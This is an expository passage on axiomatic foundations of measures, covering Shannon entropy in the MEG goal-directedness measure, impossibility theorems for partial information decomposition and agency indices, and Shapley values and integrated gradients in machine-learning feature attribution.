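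Csiszár's route to Shannon entropy avoids the dispute about independent systems. His axioms concern rules for revising a prior guess to fit new constraints. Two especially informative ones are transitivity and weak scaling. Under transitivity, if further facts narrow the possibilities, revising the interim answer gives the same result as revising the original guess with all the facts. Under weak scaling, if the only new fact is the total probability of two outcomes, their probabilities keep the same ratio. For example, if the prior guess gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and their total turns out to be 0.3, they should become 0.2 and 0.1. Minimizing squared distance would instead give 0.25 and 0.05.

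Together with some regularity conditions and a locality axiom similar to subset independence, these requirements leave only one rule when there are at least five outcomes. That rule minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior guess, which means maximizing Shannon entropy when the prior guess is uniform.

### What MEG inherits

A different entropy would give MEG a different model of an imperfect agent. For a single decision, Jizba and Korbel's solution, rewritten for utilities, makes the probability of action d proportional to

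[1 + (q − 1) c (U(d) − u)]^(1/(q−1)),

where u is the policy's expected utility and c plays a role like that of the rationality parameter β. If q is above 1, an action gets zero probability when the bracket is negative. As q approaches 1, the expression becomes the exponential that MEG uses.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent's expected utility is 0.9.

| Entropy maximized | Best action | Middle action | Worst action |
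|---|---|---|---|
| Order ½ | 0.843 | 0.114 | 0.043 |
| Shannon | 0.826 | 0.147 | 0.026 |
| Order 2 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |

These three models describe different ways of being good but imperfect at something. An agent that follows the order-2 model never makes the worst mistake. Under the order-½ model, it makes fewer middling mistakes and more bad ones. The choice of order doesn't affect the mouse with two squares. If the mouse treats both sides alike, its expected utility already determines how often it moves towards the cheese, so its score is 0.19 for every order.

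With three actions, the choice can reverse a ranking. Policy B from the earlier comparison chooses among actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and always takes the one worth 0.9. Policy E faces the same actions and takes the best one 92% of the time and the worst one 8% of the time. Suppose we rebuild MEG with order-2 model policies and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Policy | Expected utility | MEG (nats) | Order-2 version (nats) |
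|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The order-2 version penalizes E heavily for its occasional disasters because it assigns them a low probability for a competent agent. So MEG ranks better-than-random policies in one task by expected utility because it uses Shannon entropy, not because this ranking is a law of goal-directedness. For a single decision, the order-2 version also satisfies all three properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove for MEG, so those properties can't justify the choice of Shannon entropy.

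The way MEG measures accuracy justifies Shannon entropy better than the Shore–Johnson axioms do. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) interprets maximum entropy as a strategy in a game. For example, a forecaster might know only that an agent's expected utility is 0.9 in the task with actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The forecaster assigns a probability to each action, and the forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the agent takes.

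The Shannon model's average loss is 0.54 nats whether the agent's true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.9, 0, 0.1), or anything else with the same expected utility. No other forecast can guarantee a loss this small. The order-2 forecast has a slightly lower average loss for the first agent, 0.50 nats, but an infinite one for the second, because it assigns zero probability to an action that the second agent sometimes takes.

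The question is now which scoring rule to use. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. Csiszár explains that with more than two outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only proper rule that depends just on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. With two outcomes, as for the mouse, squared error also meets this condition. If the score may also depend on the probabilities of the actions not taken, squared error works for any number of actions, and the corresponding entropy is S₂.

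None of this is evidence about how real agents make mistakes, but the models make different predictions. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. In MEG's model, the probability falls by the same factor from the best action to the middle one as from the middle one to the worst. At an expected utility of 0.9, that factor is 5.6. In the order-½ model, the probability falls by a factor of 7.4 in the first step and 2.7 in the second. An experimenter who can watch a system make the same decision a few thousand times could find out which model is closer.

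## Check whether the wanted properties can hold together: dividing information among sources

Only one formula satisfies Shannon's axioms for entropy. Researchers who extended his theory to information from several sources also began with desirable properties, but some of their lists turned out to be impossible to satisfy. The same can happen with measures of agency. Two harmless-looking requirements, together with continuity, rule out every index of a single decision except one that is always zero.

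### Information from several sources

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a mouse's nose identifies the cheese's side correctly 80% of the time. The cheese's side and the nose's reading each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair has 1.72 bits, so the reading carries 0.28 bits of information about the side. A perfect nose would carry 1 bit and a useless one 0. Mutual information is never negative, and it has a chain rule like entropy's: the information about two things is the information about one of them, plus the information about the other once the first is known.

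If the mouse also uses its ears, we can ask how the two senses divide the work. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, sort the information that two sources carry about a target into three kinds:

- **Redundant** information is available from either source alone. If the nose and the ears both always identify the right side, they share 1 bit.
- **Unique** information is available from only one source, as when the nose is perfect and the ears are useless.
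- **Synergistic** information is available only from both sources together. Suppose someone tosses two coins and puts the cheese on the left if they match and on the right if they differ. Either coin alone reveals nothing about the cheese, but the two together settle the matter.

The rule in the last example is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

This approach is known as partial information decomposition. For sources A and B and a target T, the redundant part R, the unique parts U_A and U_B, and the synergistic part S must satisfy

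I(A; T) = R + U_A,

I(B; T) = R + U_B,

I(A, B; T) = R + U_A + U_B + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. With three sources there are only seven equations for 18 parts, because some information might be available, for example, either from A alone or from B and C together. An older measure avoids the problem because it is only the difference R − S. For the two coins this is −1 bit, which puzzled people who expected information to be non-negative. Williams and Beer attribute the negative values to mixing redundancy with synergy.

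They define redundancy and get the other parts by subtraction. Their axioms for redundancy are:

- **Symmetry.** The order of the sources doesn't matter.
- **Self-redundancy.** For a single source, redundancy is its mutual information with the target.
- **Monotonicity.** Adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source includes everything in one already listed.

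More than one measure satisfies these axioms. One is the smallest mutual information between any single source and the outcome. Another is the measure Williams and Beer chose, which takes the information the least informative source gives about each outcome, then averages these amounts over outcomes. In one of their examples, adapted here, cheese is in one of three tunnels. One cue reveals whether it is in tunnel one, and another whether it is in tunnel two. Wherever the cheese is, each cue narrows the three possibilities to two or fewer, so the redundancy is log 3 − log 2, or 0.58 bits. Each cue also has 0.33 bits of unique information. The remaining 0.33 bits are synergistic, because it takes both cues to show that the cheese is in tunnel three. Williams and Beer proved that their measure never makes any of these parts negative.

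Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, thought that Williams and Beer's measure failed to capture redundancy. Their example has two independent coins as sources and the pair of results as the target. The measure gives 1 bit of redundancy because each coin carries 1 bit about every outcome, even though one coin reveals only the first result and the other only the second. It compares how much information the sources carry without checking whether that information is the same. To exclude such cases, they proposed the identity property, which requires the redundant information that two sources have about their own pair to equal their mutual information, which is zero for independent coins.

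### Three bits that have to fit into two

In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that no measure can have the identity property, satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and keep every part non-negative all at once. Their proof uses two independent random bits and their exclusive-or as the three sources, and all three bits together as the target. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits of information.

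Each source has 1 bit of information about the target, and together the three have only 2 bits. If no part is negative, at least two of the sources must therefore share some information. But any two of these bits are independent and determine the third, so the target contains the same information as that pair. The identity property therefore requires every two sources to share nothing. If we impose that requirement and still assign values to the 18 parts, three of them get 1 bit each, and the others must add up to −1 bit for the total to be 2.

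These properties don't conflict when there are only two sources. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues had already found a measure, called BROJA, that satisfies all of them. It also has a plausible interpretation in terms of decisions, in which a source has unique information only if it is more useful than the other source for some decision about the target. Someone who tested the properties only on pairs of sources would have concluded that they were consistent.

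A consistent list of properties can also be too short to rule out implausible results. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives an explicit formula for two sources that satisfies every property on its list, including the identity property for independent sources. The list implies that redundancy is non-negative but allows negative synergy. Suppose one source is the reading of the 80% nose and the other is an exact copy. The formula gives 0.10 bits of redundant information, 0.18 bits unique to each source, and −0.18 bits of synergy, even though neither of two identical readings can contain anything the other lacks.

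### A conflict between ordinary properties

One could respond to the theorem by dropping the identity property, which researchers introduced to deal with a special case. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, show that this doesn't go far enough. They prove that three properties of ordinary mutual information conflict once we divide information among two or more sources:

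- **Non-negativity.** No part is negative.
- **The chain rule.** Redundant information about a pair is the redundant information about its first member, plus the redundant information about its second member once the first is known.
- **Invariance under relabelling.** Renaming the outcomes, or listing them in another order, changes nothing.

The proof again starts with two independent bits, A and B, and their exclusive-or, X. This time A and B are the sources, and the target is the pair of A and X. Suppose we apply the chain rule to A first. Source B contains no information about A, so the sources share none about it. Once A is known, source A adds no information about X, so the sources share none about X either, and the redundancy is 0.

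Now suppose we begin with X. Neither source alone gives any information about X, so they share none. But once X is known, each source is enough to work out A, so they share the whole bit, and the redundancy is now 1. The two targets differ only in the order of their members, so by invariance they should have the same redundancy.

Any two of these properties are compatible. Existing measures combine invariance with either of the other two, and Matthias and colleagues construct one that combines non-negativity with the chain rule. They also prove that non-negativity and the chain rule together imply the identity property, so a researcher who wants both must also accept identity. The table shows which of the properties several existing measures satisfy, and all of these measures are invariant under relabelling.

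| Measure | No negative parts | Chain rule | Identity property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's | Yes | No | No |
| BROJA (two sources only) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared exclusions | No | Yes | No |
| Common change in surprisal | No | No | Only for independent sources |

Matthias and colleagues consider invariance the hardest of the three to give up. For example, a forecast shouldn't leave us more uncertain about tomorrow's temperature in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. Supporters of BROJA can give up the chain rule and say that the interpretation in terms of decisions matters more.

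Anyone who gives up non-negativity must explain what negative information is. The shared exclusions measure treats it as misinformation. Suppose that A and B are both 0, so their exclusive-or is 0 too. One observer sees A and another sees B. Both can infer only that at least one of the bits is 0. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and only one has an exclusive-or of 0, so the probability of the true answer falls from ½ to ⅓. The shared knowledge is misleading, and the measure assigns it −0.58 bits. This is coherent, but it means that two sources that each provide no information about a target can still share a non-zero amount of information about it. Matthias and colleagues prove that allowing negative parts is not enough to resolve the conflict. Anyone who keeps the chain rule and invariance must also accept either this result or an equally odd one, that two sources that each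 fully determine the target may not share all the information about it.

### Whether the framework is at fault

Others think that no choice of axioms will help. In Williams and Beer's framework, each part of the information has a label listing the smallest groups of sources that provide it. These labels, when ordered, form a lattice. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the labels leave out something essential.

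They construct two systems, each with three sources and a target of three bits. In both, the first bit is available from source A alone or from B and C together, the second from B alone or from A and C together, and the third from C alone or from A and B together. In one system the target's bits are independent, so the sources carry 3 bits about it. In the other, the third bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, so the sources carry only 2. The same three labels get 1 bit each in both systems, so no formula can calculate the total from the parts. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, which Lyu and colleagues first released in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion from the redundancy axioms and the identity property for independent sources.

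The newer argument doesn't use those axioms, but it still depends on how one reads the labels. Lyu and colleagues assume that a bit available from exactly the groups in a label adds 1 to that part, whatever its relation to the target's other bits. Someone who allows negative parts can reject this and give the second system an additional part of −1, so that the parts add up to 2. When the target consists of the three sources themselves, Lyu and colleagues instead propose a new rule for adding the parts, which leaves out one of three equal contributions. Matthias and colleagues object that parts that don't add up to the total don't decompose it. In the exclusive-or example, both sides have to remove the same surplus bit, but they disagree about whether to record it as a negative part or a correction to the sum.

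An impossibility theorem can be useful to researchers. One who likes BROJA and wishes it had a chain rule now knows that no adjustment will add one without giving up something else. The proofs also supply small cases for testing intuitions. For example, it is easier to decide whether two coins share information about their own pair than whether the identity property is attractive in general. Measures that lack a desirable property can still be useful. Matthias and colleagues mention neural networks whose neurons learn by adjusting these quantities, whatever the right interpretation of the quantities is.

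### Copies of an action

The same check applies to agency. Consider an index for a single decision among finitely many actions, and three requirements:

- **Random zero.** A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0.
- **Copy invariance.** Replacing an action with several identical copies that share its probability equally doesn't change the score.
- **Continuity.** Tiny changes in the probabilities don't make the score jump.

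MEG, normalized return and the capability-conditioned score of Everitt and colleagues are all zero for uniformly random behaviour, at least where they are defined. The reason to want copy invariance is that observers can list the same actions differently. One might record that the mouse moved away from the cheese, while another also records which foot it moved first. If the choice of foot has no effect on anything, it is hard to see why recording it should make the mouse more or less goal-directed.

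But only an index that always gives 0 meets all three requirements. For example, suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 4/5 and makes its other move with probability 1/5. Splitting the move towards the cheese into four equally likely copies gives five actions, each with probability 1/5. The mouse is then choosing uniformly at random, so it scores 0. By copy invariance, it also scored 0 before the split.

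The same argument works for every positive fraction. A mouse that succeeds 99 times in 100 scores 0, because we can split the correct move into 99 copies. Perfect play is the limit of success rates of 9/10, 99/100, 999/1,000 and so on, all of which score 0, so by continuity it also scores 0. With more than two actions, we write the probabilities as fractions with a common denominator and split each action into as many copies as its numerator. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities. The proof doesn't use the goal, so changing how the measure uses the utility function can't avoid the result.

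Any two of the requirements are compatible. MEG satisfies random zero and continuity. A scale that runs from the worst achievable expected utility (0) to the best (1) satisfies copy invariance and continuity, but it gives the random mouse ½. An index that gives 1 to any system with at least one available action that it never takes, and 0 to all others, satisfies random zero and copy invariance, but it is useless because it gives 0 to a mouse that finds the cheese 99% of the time and 1 to a mouse that never finds it.

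### How MEG avoids the conflict

MEG isn't copy-invariant. In the table, the mouse always moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and only the list of actions changes.

| Copies of the move towards the cheese | Copies of the move away | Success rate of a random guess | MEG (nats) | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
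| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 89% | 0.03 | −0.80 |

Splitting the wrong move in two more than doubles the mouse's MEG. In the last row the mouse does worse than chance, so the model that best predicts its behaviour is one in which the mouse dislikes cheese. The best model reproduces the mouse's behaviour exactly in every row, so all of the change comes from the uniform guess that MEG uses for comparison. The split also raises the maximum score, which a mouse gets by always finding the cheese, from 0.69 to 1.10.

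MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that recording decisions more finely may affect MEG. None of the three properties they prove rules this out, because each compares policies only within a fixed list of actions.

With more than two distinct outcomes, copies can distort the model as well as the guess. Economists have known about this since 1960, when Gerard Debreu criticized a theory of choice whose formula has the same form as MEG's model of an imperfect agent. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) gives the standard example. A traveller is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. Adding a red bus that differs only in colour lowers the formula's probability of taking the car from ½ to ⅓, although the new bus gives the traveller no reason to drive less. In robotics, *LESS is More* (2020) describes the same problem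 in predicting which path a person will take.

The formula behaves this way because it satisfies an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that only MEG's formula is consistent with both this axiom and standard assumptions about preferences. That would be a good argument for MEG's model if the axiom were acceptable, but the paper advises against using the formula when some options are near-duplicates.

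### Which requirement to drop

Dropping continuity doesn't help, because the remaining requirements still give 0 to every mouse that sometimes errs, at least when its probabilities are fractions, so the choice is between keeping random zero and keeping copy invariance.

It is safe to drop copy invariance if the list of actions is fixed for reasons unrelated to the measurement. For example, two players using the same eight-button game controller face the same list. Dropping it is less safe when comparing different devices or tasks. A language model can express the same decision in hundreds of wordings, and treating each as a separate action could make almost any sensible answer look like an exceptional achievement.

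Another approach is to merge duplicates before measuring. This limits random zero to lists without copies, but it works only when the copies are exact. If one of the two wrong moves leaves the mouse slightly further from the cheese than the other, they no longer count as copies, and the mouse's MEG jumps from 0.19 to about 0.46. For options that are similar but not identical, economists use the nested logit model, which groups them so that adding an option mainly reduces the probabilities of others in its group. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) instead estimates similarity from a neural network's internal representations of the options, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. Both methods require a judgment about which differences between actions matter.

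Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, found a similar conflict in reasoning from incomplete information. If we know nothing about an object, maximum entropy gives a probability of ½ that it is colourful. If we define "colourful" as red, blue or green and treat each colour as a separate yes-or-no question, the probability becomes 7/8. They prove that a method that never depends on the representation and also ignores irrelevant information can conclude little more than what follows by logic. They suggest requiring invariance only under a restricted class of changes of representation, and construct methods that achieve this by measuring divergence from chosen starting distributions.

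A similar compromise seems the best choice for agency. The analyst specifies a default behaviour, gives it a score of 0 and, whenever an action is split, divides its default probability among the copies. Suppose the default mouse moves towards the cheese half the time. If the analyst splits the move away in two, the default probabilities become ½, ¼ and ¼. The 0.8 mouse still scores 0.19 under a version of MEG that uses this default both for comparison and in its model policies. This version no longer satisfies random zero, since a mouse that chooses uniformly among the three listed moves scores 0.06. But that mouse finds the cheese only a third of the time, less often than the default mouse.

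The analyst then has to defend the default. For a language model, a developer might use its behaviour before the final stage of training as the default. The score would then measure how far that stage moved the model towards the goal, so a model that pursued the goal just as strongly beforehand would score 0.

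## Check what the theorem takes as given: Shapley values in attribution and voting

A default behaviour resolves the conflict over copied actions, but the axioms don't determine which default to use. A choice like this can remain open even when a sound theorem leaves only one measure. The best-known case is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing a joint gain. It is the only rule that satisfies his axioms. Researchers now cite that theorem to support different methods of explaining machine-learning predictions, and one method can give an input half the credit while another gives it none.

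### Dividing a joint gain

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each group S of players can obtain without the others. Suppose Ann can earn 10 alone, Ben can earn 20 alone, and together they can earn 50. The problem is how to divide the 50.

Shapley's rule imagines the players joining one at a time in a random order, and gives each player the average amount that their arrival adds. Ann adds 10 if she comes first and 30 if she comes second, so she gets 20. Ben adds 20 or 40, so he gets 30. For n players, the formula is

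φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The usual axioms are:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
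- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares of the two.

The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists Shapley's original axioms. There are only three because his version of efficiency already covers null players.

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. Ann and Ben's game is the sum of three: one that pays 10 whenever Ann is present, one that pays 20 whenever Ben is present, and one that pays 20 only when both are. The null player axiom and efficiency give the first piece to Ann and the second to Ben. Symmetry and efficiency split the third equally. By additivity, Ann gets 10 + 10 and Ben gets 20 + 10. Every game breaks up this way in exactly one way, so the axioms determine every share.

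In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value from a different set of axioms. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with monotonicity: if a game changes so that a player adds at least as much as before to every group, that player's share must not fall. Applied in both directions, this means that a player who adds the same amounts in two games gets the same share in both. Removing Ben's separate 20 doesn't change what Ann adds to any group, so her share stays the same. If we then remove Ann's separate 10, Ben's share of the reduced game stays the same. Only the 20 that they must earn together remains, and by symmetry Ben gets 10 of it. He therefore also gets 10 of the 30 that was there before we removed Ann's 10, which leaves 20 for Ann. Since removing Ben's 20 didn't change her share, she also gets 20 of the original 50.

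Young's version needs symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, correct an influential paper that called symmetry redundant. Their counterexample is a rule that adds the players in a fixed order and credits each with the value they add. This rule satisfies efficiency and monotonicity, but if three players earn 1 together and any smaller group earns nothing, the last player gets everything.

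Additivity is the least obvious of Shapley's own axioms, and it leads the Shapley value to ignore some differences between games. Suppose three players earn 30 together and nothing alone. Each gets 10 whether every pair can earn 0 or every pair can earn 30. The difference between those two games is a game in which everyone gets 0, and by additivity, adding it to any other three-player game leaves the shares unchanged. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) argues that too many differences between games are lost this way. With three or more players, the order of adding players that gives the best results can change while every Shapley value stays the same.

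Someone with a single game to settle might also ask why a rule's behaviour in other games should matter. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) answers this well by showing that the axioms single out the Shapley value even when imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting the original game's subgames. A subgame is the same game with only some of the players.

### Three ways to remove a feature

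Feature attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the model's input features. SHAP, a popular family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as players and the prediction as the joint gain. The value v(S) should be the prediction the model makes when it has only the features in S. But most models can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to decide what to put in their place.

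Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants who own a home and 0 to everyone else. The data also record who pays property tax, and in these data that is exactly the homeowners, who make up half the applicants. The model ignores the tax feature. To explain a homeowner's score of 1, the analyst could fill in missing features in at least three ways:

- copy them from a reference applicant, here someone with no home and no tax bill;
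- draw them at random from the data, ignoring the features that are present;
- average the scores of the applicants who match the features that are present.

| | Reference applicant | Random draw | Matching applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with home only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with tax only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of home | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
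| Shapley value of tax | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The tax feature gets nothing under the first two methods and half the credit under the third. Each column defines a cooperative game, and the shares in all three satisfy Shapley's axioms. The null player axiom doesn't guarantee the home feature all the credit, because the axiom applies to the game and not to the model. In the third game the tax feature isn't a null player, because learning that someone pays the tax raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1.

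Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions of the method make the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since the theorem still settles how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen the game. But the choice of game matters in practice. They trained a model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. Averaging over matching patients also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a lending model ignores applicants' sex could wrongly conclude from such a result that the model uses it.

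Matching also fails when data are sparse. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, any one feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives all ten features equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise can cause this. One can instead match patients whose measurements are close, but the shares then depend on the cutoff chosen.

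Random draws also have a problem, because they require the model to score people who don't exist, such as homeowners with no tax bill. Suppose a second model uses the tax feature and ignores the home feature. It gives every real applicant the same score as the first, and nothing in the training data favours either model. Random draws give all the credit to home in the first model and to tax in the second, while matching gives the same explanation for both.

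Random draws or a reference applicant are better for finding out what the model's formula uses, and matching is better for finding out which facts about an applicant reveal the score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (roughly, when one largely repeats another), no ranking drawn from a single model can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. With the two lending models, for example, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, a stable one has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't avoid the conflict by leaving features tied. The feature that SHAP ranked first was unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. *The Attribution Impossibility* attributes the problem to the practice of explaining one model at a time, not to SHAP, which calculates each model's Shapley values correctly.

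Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that Shapley's axioms justify only the way of combining the values of groups, which can't correct a badly chosen value function. Of the four axioms, they would insist only on efficiency, because it makes the shares add up to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. Dropping the other three allows rules designed for a particular purpose. In one of their examples, a model adds features 1 and 2, which are independent, and ignores feature 3, which is correlated with feature 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley values assign 30%, 50% and 20% of the variance in the output to the three features. An alternative called proportional marginal effects assigns 50%, 50% and 0%.

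The result can be surprising even when the removal methods agree. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0. In a small example of the same kind, a model has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 4 if feature 2 is 0 and 0 if feature 2 is 1. Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1.

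| Features known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2's is −0.5. Yet feature 1 alone guarantees the output, and changing feature 2 would make no difference. The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide the gap between this output and the average output among the features, and do not measure which features guarantee the output.

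### Integrated gradients and the missing axiom

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, avoids switching features on and off. The analyst chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. Each feature gets credit for the part of the change in output that comes from its own movement:

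IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where F is the model and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Suppose the model outputs (x₁ + x₂)³, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (5, 1). The output rises from 0 to 216. At every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output is equally sensitive to both features, but the first moves five times as far, so integrated gradients assigns it 180 and the second 36. Shapley values with the same baseline are 170 and 46, because they average the effects of moving each feature all the way in a single step. If we cut each feature's movement into many tiny steps and treat every step as a player, the Shapley values, summed for each feature, approach 180 and 36.

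The two methods can differ more than this. If the model outputs the smaller of the two features, the output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second feature because it is the smaller one throughout. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, but their definition gives 0.5 each, since neither feature alone can raise the minimum.

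The 2017 paper defended integrated gradients with a list of axioms. Completeness, another name for efficiency, requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. A feature the model ignores must get 0. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. The paper claimed that only path methods, which follow a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy these four axioms, and that only the straight path also treats interchangeable features alike.

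Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the first claim was false if it covers only paths on which no feature turns back, as the theorem behind it does. That theorem came from research on sharing costs, where serving more demand never costs less and nobody's share is negative. In a neural network, however, increasing a feature can lower the output, so attributions must sometimes be negative, and the axioms no longer exclude paths that overshoot and turn back.

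For example, suppose the model multiplies two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (½, ½). One path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, ½), then to (½, ½). The second feature gets ½ for the second segment, and the first feature gets −¼ for the third. The attributions add up to ¼, the change in output, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But the first feature gets a negative score even though increasing it never lowers the output.

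Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom that rules this out. Under it, no attribution may be negative if moving any feature towards its actual value never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the axiom about ignored features are exactly those that average over paths on which no feature turns back. This family is still large, and includes integrated gradients, which uses one path, and baseline Shapley values, which average over the paths that move one feature at a time.

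The second claim also failed, as Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas had shown in 2021. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values and equal baselines, so a path can satisfy it by being straight in those cases and still be curved in all others. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved several characterizations that do single out integrated gradients. One adds the requirement that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. Another requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In the example above, scores of 180 and 36 meet this requirement, while 170 and 46 do not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for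 investors in a joint fund than for features of a model, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

All these theorems take the baseline as given. In the example with an output of 216, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (5, 0) changes the attributions from 180 and 36 to 0 and 91. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets exactly 0 because it already matches the baseline, which is a problem if the black pixels show the object itself, such as a blackbird. Researchers have tried averaging over black and white baselines, or over training images. Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice as useful flexibility. A lender telling a rejected applicant what to change can pick a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit. That choice is sensible, but it makes the explanation depend on a decision about what the applicant should be told.

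### What completeness costs

Many people read attributions as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. One study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how much the treatment improved survival. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022 preprint, later published in PNAS), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this inference is unreliable for any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

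For example, in a model with a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and two models output x and 3x − 2x². Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in each model. But raising the feature to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.88, so a user can't predict from the attribution which way the output will move.

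Linearity extends the argument to several features. Bilodeau and colleagues use the word to mean that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. They prove that if a class of models includes certain simple piecewise linear functions, then for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both. Moderately sized neural networks form such a class.

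They express the result in terms of a test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing one behaviour, such as a rising output, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing the other. A coin toss achieves 50% on each. If a test sees only a complete and linear attribution, its sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 100%, so it can't guarantee better results than guessing.

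This result describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They then tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

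They advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, one can change the watermark's pixels many times and check whether the output changes. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this guarantee is practical only for questions about a few features.

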